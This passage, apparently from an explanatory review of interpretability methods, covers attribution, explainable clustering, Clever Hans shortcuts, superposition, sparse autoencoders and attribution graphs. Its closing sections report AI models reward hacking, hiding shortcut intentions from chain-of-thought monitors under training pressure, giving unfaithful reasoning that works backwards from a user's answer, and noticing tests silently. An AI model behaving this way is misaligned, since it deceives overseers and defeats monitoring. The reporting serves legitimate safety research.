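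In one test, the researchers started from blurred X-rays of bones and joints and restored the pixels in order of importance. They tracked the probability that the network assigned to the corpus's class and scored each ordering by the area under the resulting curve. When the X-ray and the corpus came from different classes, COCOA scored 0.59 with one attribution method, the label-free approach scored 0.33, and a random order scored 0.41. The label-free approach scored lowest because it favoured pixels that make an X-ray resemble itself, which tend to count against the other class. This network was trained with labels, but COCOA also did better than the label-free approach on this kind of question for two self-supervised models.

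COCOA can't explain a resemblance to a corpus if the model has learned nothing about that corpus. A poor choice of examples can also hide a flaw. If both the sick patients in the corpus and the healthy people in the foil have text on their X-rays, the effect of the text largely cancels out, and the scores would barely reflect how strongly the text affects the representation.

### Splitting a similarity into pairs

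Many uses of a representation depend on which inputs it places close together. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduces BiLRP, a method that explains why a model treats two images as similar by dividing the similarity among pairs of parts, one from each image.

For the simplified X-rays, the inner product of two representations is 4tt′ + ss′, where t′ and s′ belong to the second image. The first term comes from text in both images and the second from shadows in both. The sick patient whose X-ray has text has a similarity of 4 with the healthy person whose X-ray also has text, all from the text. That patient's similarity with the other sick patient, whose X-ray has no text, is only 1, all from the shadows. The pair scores show that the network places the sick patient closer to a healthy person than to someone with the same disease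 because of the shared text.

In a deep network, BiLRP starts with the similarity at a chosen layer and works backwards. At each step it takes the score of a pair of units, one for each image, and divides it among pairs of units in the layer below:

R_jj′ = Σ_kk′ [ a_j a_j′ ρ(w_jk) ρ(w_j′k′) / Σ_jj′ a_j a_j′ ρ(w_jk) ρ(w_j′k′) ] R_kk′

Here R_kk′ is the score of a pair in the upper layer, a_j is the activity of unit j in the lower layer and w_jk is the weight that connects it to unit k. The function ρ(w) = w + γ max(w, 0) gives more influence to positive weights. A lower pair receives a high score if both its units were active and strongly connected to a high-scoring pair above. The shares of each upper pair add up to one, so the total score stays the same from layer to layer. For networks that use a common type of unit and add no constants to their sums, the final scores add up exactly to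 the similarity.

The user chooses the two inputs, the layer and γ. With γ = 0 the method reduces to a simpler one that is noisy in deep networks, and Eberle and colleagues got better explanations with positive values. Tracking every pair of units would take far too much computation in a large network, but Eberle and colleagues showed that the same scores can be computed by explaining each number in the representation separately for each image, then multiplying and adding the results.

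Researchers have since applied BiLRP to models that compare texts, according to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025). *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) scores pairs of words and image regions in models like CLIP. One test arranged four pictures in a grid, such as a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop, and measured how much of each explanation linked a word to the right picture. Pairwise scores recovered links that scores for single parts missed.

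An anomaly detector returns a single number for how unusual an input is. Many detectors calculate it from the distances between the input and normal training examples. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) explains such a score by first dividing it among the training examples, giving the most to the nearest ones. It then divides each example's share among the input's pixels in proportion to their squared differences from that example. If an image's three pixels differ from the nearest example by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the third receives about 97 per cent of that example's share.

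### Clusters that are easy to describe

In k-means, the boundary between two clusters can depend on every feature. A supermarket customer might belong to a cluster because a weighted sum of 40 purchase totals exceeds some value. An analyst can require the clusters to have short descriptions from the start, instead of explaining them afterwards.

*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2020) proposes assigning data points to clusters with a small decision tree. Each branching point compares one feature with one threshold, such as "spends more than £20 a week on vegetables", and each of the k leaves is a cluster. A customer's path through the tree gives the complete reason for the assignment and uses at most k − 1 features.

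These simple rules sometimes reproduce the best k-means clusters exactly. For the rectangle with corners (0,0), (0,4), (6,0) and (6,4), the rule "first coordinate below 3" gives the best two clusters. But other data can't be split this way without a loss. Suppose six points form two diagonal rows, (0,2), (1,1), (2,0) and (2,4), (3,3), (4,2). K-means groups each row together, with a within-cluster sum of squares of 8. No single threshold on either coordinate can separate the rows. The best threshold puts (0,2) and (1,1) in one cluster and the remaining four points in the other, which raises the sum to 12.5, or about 1.56 times the best value.

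The price of explainability is the largest possible ratio, over all data sets, of the cost of the best clustering that a tree with k leaves can produce to the cost of the best unrestricted clustering with k clusters. Dasgupta and colleagues showed that for k-means with two clusters, this ratio is never more than 4 and is close to 3 for some data sets with many features.

Researchers know most about k-medians, a relative of k-means that adds up absolute differences in each feature instead of squared distances. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that its price is at most

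1 + H(k − 1), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For ten clusters, H(9) is about 2.83, so a suitable tree costs at most about 3.83 times as much as the best unrestricted clustering.

The proof analyses a procedure that starts with a good ordinary clustering and picks thresholds at random from all those that separate at least two centres still together, until every centre has its own leaf. Suppose a point lies at distance d from its own centre, and the other k − 1 centres all lie at a much larger distance D, each in a different direction. While m of these distant centres remain with the point, the next threshold cuts the point off from its own centre with probability about d/(mD). This mistake adds about D to the point's distance from its assigned centre, so the expected extra distance at that stage is about d/m. Adding up the stages from m = k − 1 down to 1 gives d × H(k − 1), on top of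 the original d. The hard part of the proof was showing that no other arrangement of centres is worse.

No procedure can do much better in general, because Gupta and colleagues also found data sets on which every tree has about ln k times the error of the best clustering when k is large. For k-means, they proved that the worst-case ratio grows no faster than a constant times k ln ln k, and earlier examples show that it grows at least as fast as a constant times k. The gap between these bounds is small, since ln ln k is below 2 even for a thousand clusters. But the constants are not specified, so these results give no exact limit for ten clusters.

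*SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) still gave these as the best known general bounds. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI research agent that has since proved a related result for k-medians. If either the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed, a procedure with no random choices can find a tree that meets the 1 + H(k − 1) limit.

These are worst cases, and analysts will often do much better. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) proves that for k-medians the price of explainability stays close to 1, even with many clusters, if the groups are far enough apart and contain few extreme points. The result also depends on how the tree is built. An ordinary decision tree trained with the clusters as labels can do badly. Dasgupta and colleagues tested one on two groups of 500 points each, with two outliers far above them that belonged together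 in a third cluster. The tree split the large groups first, which also separated the outliers. With only three leaves, at least one outlier then had to share a cluster with ordinary points, and the clustering error grows without limit as the outliers move further away. Argov and Wagner found that a standard decision tree also performed poorly on larger real data sets, and designed a method that can fit a tree to any existing clustering.

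Slanted boundaries that combine several features can reproduce k-means clusters exactly, and extra leaves can lower the k-means objective, but both make the explanation longer. A tree also explains only the clusters it creates, which may differ from the ones the analyst originally found. It works best when its thresholds are on features that mean something to people, such as a patient's age rather than the brightness of one pixel.

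### Right for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended gestures from people nearby. In machine learning, a model shows the Clever Hans effect when it gets the right answer by relying on an irrelevant cue. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP and related methods to look for this effect in models trained without class labels.

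In their first test, they trained a simple classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using representations from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and captions. All the positive images came from a public GitHub collection that combined many sources. Most of the negative images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had collected them before the pandemic.

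The classifier's accuracy was 88.6 per cent, with sick and healthy people weighted equally. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was only 75.2 per cent. It wrongly reported COVID-19 in ten of the 25 GitHub test images from healthy people. This 40 per cent error rate is imprecise because the sample is so small.

BiLRP showed that the representation treated pairs of COVID-19 images as similar largely because both had text or other markings. The classifier had partly learned to recognise where an X-ray came from. A separate analysis found that it counted markings in the upper right corner, which were typical of the NIH images, as evidence against the disease. Healthy people's X-rays from GitHub had different markings and were often misclassified as COVID-19.

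This test had no supervised network for comparison. Merging the two collections also made an image's source a strong clue to the diagnosis, which could mislead a supervised model as well. The study's tests on everyday photographs allow a better comparison because they include a supervised baseline with the same basic design. They also include SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two self-supervised models that learn to give similar representations to altered versions of the same picture. The researchers trained simple classifiers on each model's representations to tell apart eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish.

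| Accuracy (%) | Trucks | Trucks, logo added to every picture | Fish | Fish, people in the picture | Fish, no people in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

Some photographs of garbage trucks had a text logo in the lower left corner, and BiLRP showed that CLIP's similarities depended on it. Adding a similar logo to every truck picture barely affected the other models, but CLIP fell from first place to second, behind the supervised network. Trucks misclassified as garbage trucks made up 55.1 per cent of CLIP's errors, compared with under 15 per cent for the other models.

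In the fish pictures, the similarities computed by all three models trained without class labels depended on the people holding the fish, while those computed by the supervised network depended more on the fish. When the researchers tested pictures with people in them, after adjusting for how often people appear with each kind of fish, SimCLR lost 3.6 percentage points, Barlow Twins lost 7.5, and the supervised network lost 2.0.

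These drops probably overstate the harm. Three of the four models, including the supervised one, scored even lower on pictures without people. A model's overall accuracy must lie between its accuracies on two parts of the same test, so the adjustment must have lowered some scores. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse when people were present. For SimCLR, the pattern of errors is stronger evidence of harm. More than 70 per cent of its mistakes, and of Barlow Twins', were guesses of the six kinds of fish that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4 per cent for the supervised network.

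The supervised network also had an advantage because it had learned from ImageNet, the labelled collection that the truck and fish classes came from. But its similarities were flawed too, matching wheels in one truck picture with the roof in another.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the shortcuts mainly to how the models learn. SimCLR and Barlow Twins train on different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle often appears in both, which makes the crops easy to match. CLIP matches pictures with captions, and visible text or a face can help identify the right caption, which is why the same logo misled CLIP but barely affected the other models. But the training objective only makes a cue prominent in the representation. The presence of people becomes a shortcut for classifying fish because some kinds of fish appear with people in photographs more often than others.

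### A harmless change in image resizing

The same study tested anomaly detectors for factories. Defects are rare and varied, so these detectors usually learn only from pictures of good products. The researchers built a simple one, D2Neighbors, which scores a picture by its squared distance from the most similar training pictures. They kept five product types on which it worked well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

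An attribution map showed that most of each score came from the defects, but part came from the background. The researchers then split the scores by frequency, which separates broad shapes from fine detail. Much of the unwanted part came from very fine detail, such as wood grain or the individual bristles of a toothbrush.

They next simulated a small software update. The original program had shrunk each picture with a crude method that left it grainy, and the new one used a better method that smoothed it. Although the pictures were cleaner, the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Smoothing had removed fine detail that contributed to every picture's score, so many defective products scored below the alarm threshold.

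A version of the detector that added up absolute rather than squared differences fell even further, from 0.93 to 0.74, because small differences across the whole picture counted for more. PatchCore, a more advanced detector that uses a pretrained neural network, had the same problem and fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

In 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues compared detectors' attribution maps with outlines of the true defects. One detector separated good from damaged wood with a score of 94.7 out of 100, but its maps matched the outlines with a score of only about 32. It responded mainly to the stripes in the wood, while the real defects were small holes. The researchers traced this to the detector's design, which more training data would not fix. With thousands of pixels, the distances from a new picture to different training pictures become nearly equal, so the detector ends up measuring how far the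 picture is from the average one.

### Why testing missed the flaws, and what repaired them

Developers usually test a model on examples held back from the same collection as the training data. These contain the same logos, markings and grainy pixels, so a model that relies on such cues scores well. An overall average can also hide a weak group, as it did here when the perfect score on NIH images masked worse results on the other source. Scoring the two sources separately would have revealed the problem, but only to someone who knew where each X-ray came from and thought to check. BiLRP needed neither the sources nor the diagnoses, although a person still had to look at the result and recognise that text on an X-ray is irrelevant.

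Once the researchers knew the cue, simple repairs worked well. In an early layer of CLIP, they removed the few channels that responded most to text. Removing ten raised accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5 to 85.0 per cent without lowering accuracy on the original pictures. Removing twenty lowered both accuracies to 81.2 per cent, presumably because some of those channels also carried useful information.

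The researchers blurred every picture before training and using the defect detectors. With the blur, D2Neighbors scored 0.93 and PatchCore 0.96 after the change in resizing, better than either had scored originally. Blurring could hide defects as fine as the noise it removes, so a factory would have to check that it suits the product. The study reports no fix for the X-ray or fish classifiers.

*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) instead describes a method that removes unwanted cues from the training data. The resulting models consistently outperformed those trained on the original data and came close to an ideal model trained on clean data. Even so, the paper describes detecting such cues as well established and removing them as an open challenge.

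### When many models share one representation

A supervised classifier with a bad shortcut may fail at only one task. But developers often reuse a large pretrained model's representations for many tasks. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the 2024 study's researchers work, warns that a flaw in these representations can spread to every model built on them. If a representation makes text prominent and lung damage faint, classifiers for pneumonia and tuberculosis may both rely on text. Each team could fix its own classifier, but every later team would have to do the same. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore recommend repairing the shared model, though retraining it can be expensive.

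Evidence from pathology, the study of diseased tissue, suggests that the problem is common. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten foundation models, which are large pretrained models for many uses, that turn microscope images of tissue into representations. All ten strongly represented which medical centre an image came from. Centres stain and scan tissue in different ways that have nothing to do with the disease. For nine of the models, the representation was enough to identify the centre with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy, according to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025).

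This alone does not show that a diagnosis depends on the centre because, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out, information can be present in a representation without affecting a prediction. But the study of ten models also traced mistakes in classifying cancers to images of other types of tissue from the same centre. One would expect this pattern if similar staining had made different diseases look alike.

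A later evaluation of 20 pathology models also found that none was fully robust. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, correcting both the colours of the images and the representations did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres. Further training may help more. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applied it to ten models and measured whether biology or the medical centre had more influence on which images the models represented as similar. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports one case in which such training raised robustness from about 0.72 to 0.87 and generally preserved or improved performance on later tasks. It also warns that forcing a model to ignore differences between centres can remove useful information. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers than another, some of the difference between their images is biological.

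## Why can developers not read a deep network's reasoning from its weights?

Researchers could repair CLIP by removing channels that responded to text, but some of those channels probably had other functions too. Deep networks contain many parts like these. A developer can inspect or delete any of them, but often can't say what they do.

The most obvious obstacle is size. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has about eight billion weights, and a person who read one every second would need about 250 years to finish. A computer can search the weights much faster, but only if someone tells it what to look for. A weight of 0.3 between two units could connect "Dallas" with "Texas" or a comma with a full stop, depending on what the units represent, and the model file doesn't include that information. The order of the weights is also arbitrary, because swapping two units in a layer, along with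 all their connections, changes the file without changing the model's outputs.

Deep networks are hard to read partly because a single unit, called a neuron, can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### Three features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) showed how such mixtures can arise. A representation has as many dimensions as it has numbers. Features don't interfere with each other if their directions are at right angles, but a space has only as many such directions as dimensions. In superposition, a representation holds more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles and some features can interfere with each other.

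Imagine a network that must record whether a picture contains a cat, a car or a tree, using only two numbers. Let f be the list of the three features' strengths. The network compresses f into a representation x and then reads the features back as f′. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the two steps as

x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The matrix W contains one direction for each feature, Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In this example, the constants b are zero and the three directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for cats, (−1/2, √3/2) for cars and (−1/2, −√3/2) for trees. To read a feature back, the network takes the inner product of x with that feature's direction. Each direction's inner product with itself is 1, and its inner product with either of the others is −0.5.

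| The picture contains | Stored numbers | Readout for cat, car, tree | After discarding negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A cat and a car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A cat, a car and a tree | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single object exactly. It reads two objects at half their strength, and three cancel out completely.

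Whether superposition reduces the error depends on how often objects appear together. Suppose each appears independently with probability p. Exactly two appear with probability 3p²(1 − p), giving a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and all three appear with probability p³, giving a squared error of 3. The average error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. A network that stored only cats and cars, at right angles, would recover both perfectly but miss every tree, so its average error would be p. If p is 0.01, the average error is about 0.00015 with superposition and 0.01 without trees. If p is above about 0.46, dropping the trees gives the smaller error. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* also switched abruptly between storing features with and without superposition, and arranged overlapping features in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes.

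The example also produces polysemantic neurons. The first stored number is 1 for a cat alone and −0.5 for a car or a tree alone, so anyone who studied only that number would find a neuron that reacts to all three. The network as a whole still tells them apart perfectly when they appear separately.

Real networks have much more room. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of only about 1/64 in size, so a network can store many features with little interference between any two. But the interference adds up when many features are active. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), for a single linear map to read back every combination of active features, the layer's width must be nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features. Ten times as many active features would therefore need a layer nearly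 a hundred times as wide. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that some features also have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Finding all the directions might therefore still not explain everything.

The Anthropic researchers wrote of their small networks that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Most later work on language models still assumed that something similar happens in those models, and tried to undo it.

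### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder turns each representation x of the original network into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most of the numbers in z at zero. Each position in z is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application of this method to language models.

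With three positions in z, an autoencoder could recover the cat, car and tree directions of the example. Suppose the analyst adds a fourth. A picture with a cat and a car is stored at (0.5, 0.87), and describing it with the two separate features incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the fourth feature points straight at (0.5, 0.87), it can describe the picture by itself, with a penalty of λ. Where cats and cars often appear together, training therefore favours a "cat and car" feature that the original network never had. The penalty also lowers the strengths of features. For a single feature of strength 1, the autoencoder minimises (1 − z)² + λz, so z = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the result is 0.9.

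A popular variant removes the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers in z. This avoids the shrinkage, but the analyst has to choose k, and real inputs don't all contain the same number of features. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) used this variant on a network trained on recordings of brain activity.

A sparse autoencoder is itself an unsupervised model. Nobody gives it a correct list of features, so its results depend on the number of features it is set to learn, the penalty and the random seed, much as k-means clusters depend on the units and the starting centres. Paulo and Belrose found that their autoencoders learned different features from different seeds. Autoencoders with the penalty agreed more across seeds than those that kept the k largest numbers, even when both used equally few features at a time.

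### Following one answer through a model

A list of features does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to show this, connecting the features active on one prompt into a diagram of steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied these graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model.

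The method in *Circuit Tracing* starts by training a replacement model, which uses more readable features in place of some of the original model's neurons. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. These features imitate only the layers that process each position in the text separately. The replacement model keeps the original attention layers, which move information between positions. For each prompt, the researchers add unexplained error terms to cover whatever the replacement failed to reproduce. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, delete the weakest connections, and manually group features with similar meanings.

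One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answered "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph contained the two-step route, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". It also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut as well.

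Because the graph describes the replacement, the researchers tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital led it to give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with the California features from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain that answer, so it is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step.

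The same study found that the model sometimes prepares a rhyme in advance, although the pretraining objective scores only the next word. In one couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the line that ended with that word. When the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the matching word in 70 per cent of cases.

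These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them what they judged to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. Some tests also push the model far outside its normal range. To make it give a synonym of "small" instead of the opposite, the researchers had to insert the synonym features at six times their usual strength. The graphs also couldn't show why the attention layers move information from one word rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cover part of this gap.

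### How far to trust the tools

A readable feature may reveal little about what a model has learned. To score readability automatically, researchers typically have a language model describe a feature, then test whether the description predicts which new texts will activate it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores cannot separate trained language models from models with random weights. Even a random network turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and a description of it will score well. The score measures whether people can describe a feature, not whether the model does anything useful with it. The Dallas experiment is more convincing because it changed the model's answer in a way that the proposed mechanism predicted.

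Disagreement between seeds is a separate and probably smaller problem. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most of the unstable features, which have little effect individually, respond to rare details of how a text is written.

Another fair test of sparse autoencoders is whether they beat simpler methods at practical tasks. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests can skip the search for features and use labelled examples to train a small classifier directly on a model's representations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. But training a classifier requires knowing in advance what to look for, so sparse autoencoders keep an advantage where nobody has thought of the right label yet.

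The hardest problem is that several explanations of the same behaviour can pass the same tests. Suppose two neurons, a and b, both equal 1 whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, and the model answers "Texas" if a + b is more than 0.5. An analyst who deletes b finds that the model still answers "Texas", and may conclude that a is the mechanism. Another analyst who deletes a may conclude the same about b. Anyone who deletes one neuron at a time could conclude that neither matters. Only deleting both shows that the answer depends on them, but testing every pair among a thousand neurons would take 499,500 tests, and testing larger groups would take even more.

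Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes to the answer in almost every prompt they studied. Their graphs also depend on which replacement model they trained, how many connections they deleted and how they grouped the rest. They warn that some indirect routes in a graph may not exist in the original model. Experiments on the original model can rule out many wrong explanations, but more than one explanation may still fit the results. This is the identifiability problem again, applied to mechanisms instead of hidden factors.

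### Are single neurons readable after all?

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, revisited evidence he had helped to collect. He and a colleague had once found a car feature in an image model that seemed to spread across neurons for dogs, and they took this as a sign of superposition. He now argues that no later part of the network reads the car feature back from those neurons. He also blames design flaws for the hard-to-interpret neurons in the model's last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

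Cammarata's team treated the positive and negative activity of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as separate halves. They estimated that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. On this view, much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons whose one job has broadened by association. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and says the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job and how much weak activity one counts.

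*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides similar evidence by examining what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model became active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes the word "John" more likely, which connects two subjects that otherwise seem unrelated. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

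Understanding individual neurons is not enough to understand a whole model, because a single output may involve a great many of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter at any one time. In one of its tests, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of the model studied raised prediction error by just 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measures how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same limit on error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, because it has so many more in total.

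The superposition hypothesis could still hold despite this criticism. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in total, and each neuron adds its own fixed direction to a shared list of 4,096 numbers that later layers take as input. At most 4,096 of these directions can be at right angles to each other, so the list would contain overlapping signals even if every neuron had one clear function. The new results give good reason to start with neurons, but they don't make the representations between layers readable.

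Outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques also work on commercial models whose designs are secret, as testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

### What the tools were for by late 2026

Developers have become less ambitious about explaining networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, but it now gives more attention to work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as catching bad behaviour and finding out afterwards what caused it.

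Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) presented a variant of sparse autoencoders and called them a valuable tool, but researchers now have other options. One is the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts from a model's middle layers by estimating how small changes there would affect what comes later. It averages these estimates over many positions in many texts, and some positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported that grouping similar representations and largely discarding the noisy groups recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

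*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of features with ordinary sentences. One copy of a language model describes a representation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild it from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes registered that it was being tested without saying so. The researchers confirmed such findings with independent methods.

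This confirmation matters because the objective rewards a description for being useful to the second copy, even if it is false. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which harmless-looking words stood for something else. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, so this does not seem to have happened on a large scale. Auditors can use the method to decide where to look, even if some of its sentences are wrong.

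### Can a model's written reasoning serve as its explanation?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text sometimes doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph of its computation instead showed one route that estimated the sum as near 92 and another that computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. The model had learned to describe addition from texts by people but had learned to add from a different kind of training signal, and nothing in training made its description match its method.

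That account came after the answer. Reasoning written beforehand could be more trustworthy, since the model reads its own earlier words as it continues. The researchers tested this with a calculation that required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not work out internally. In one version, the prompt said that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. (With the angle in radians, it is about 0.76.) The graph showed the model working backwards from the user's answer, although the written steps looked like a calculation. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to reach the new one. With an easier step, the square root of 64, the model calculated 8 whatever the user suggested.

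Written reasoning can still be very useful for catching misbehaviour. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used one language model to read the reasoning of another, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. They were looking for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Reading the reasoning could catch this far more effectively than watching only actions and outputs, even when the reader was a weaker model, GPT-4o. Lightly penalising models for bad intentions in their reasoning could improve behaviour, but with too much pressure, they learned to hide their intentions and kept taking shortcuts.

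Google later observed something similar. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

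The penalty is the likely cause, because in a similar run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Someone who judged the first run by its reasoning alone would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest, when it was only mentioning its shortcuts less often. It still mentioned nearly two thirds of them at the end, so the text had lost much, but not all, of its value as evidence.

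Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep written reasoning informative. When a problem is too long to solve in one pass, a model has to write down intermediate steps, and a reader can then see what the answer depends on. As models improve, they need to write down less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models also differ in how well they control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

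## What can developers predict before they train a model?

Developers want to know what a model will be like before they train it because a finished model is hard to interpret. They can very accurately forecast its average error in predicting the next word, but they are much worse at forecasting which skills and habits it will have.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's average error to the resources used in training. Developers train a series of small models, fit the formula to their errors, and use it to estimate the error of a much larger model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) was an influential early example. The form that most researchers now use comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

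L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average next-word error, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because even a perfect model could not always predict the next word. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.3, for example, multiplying the number of weights by ten halves the second term. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget can also use the formula to choose between a larger model and more text.

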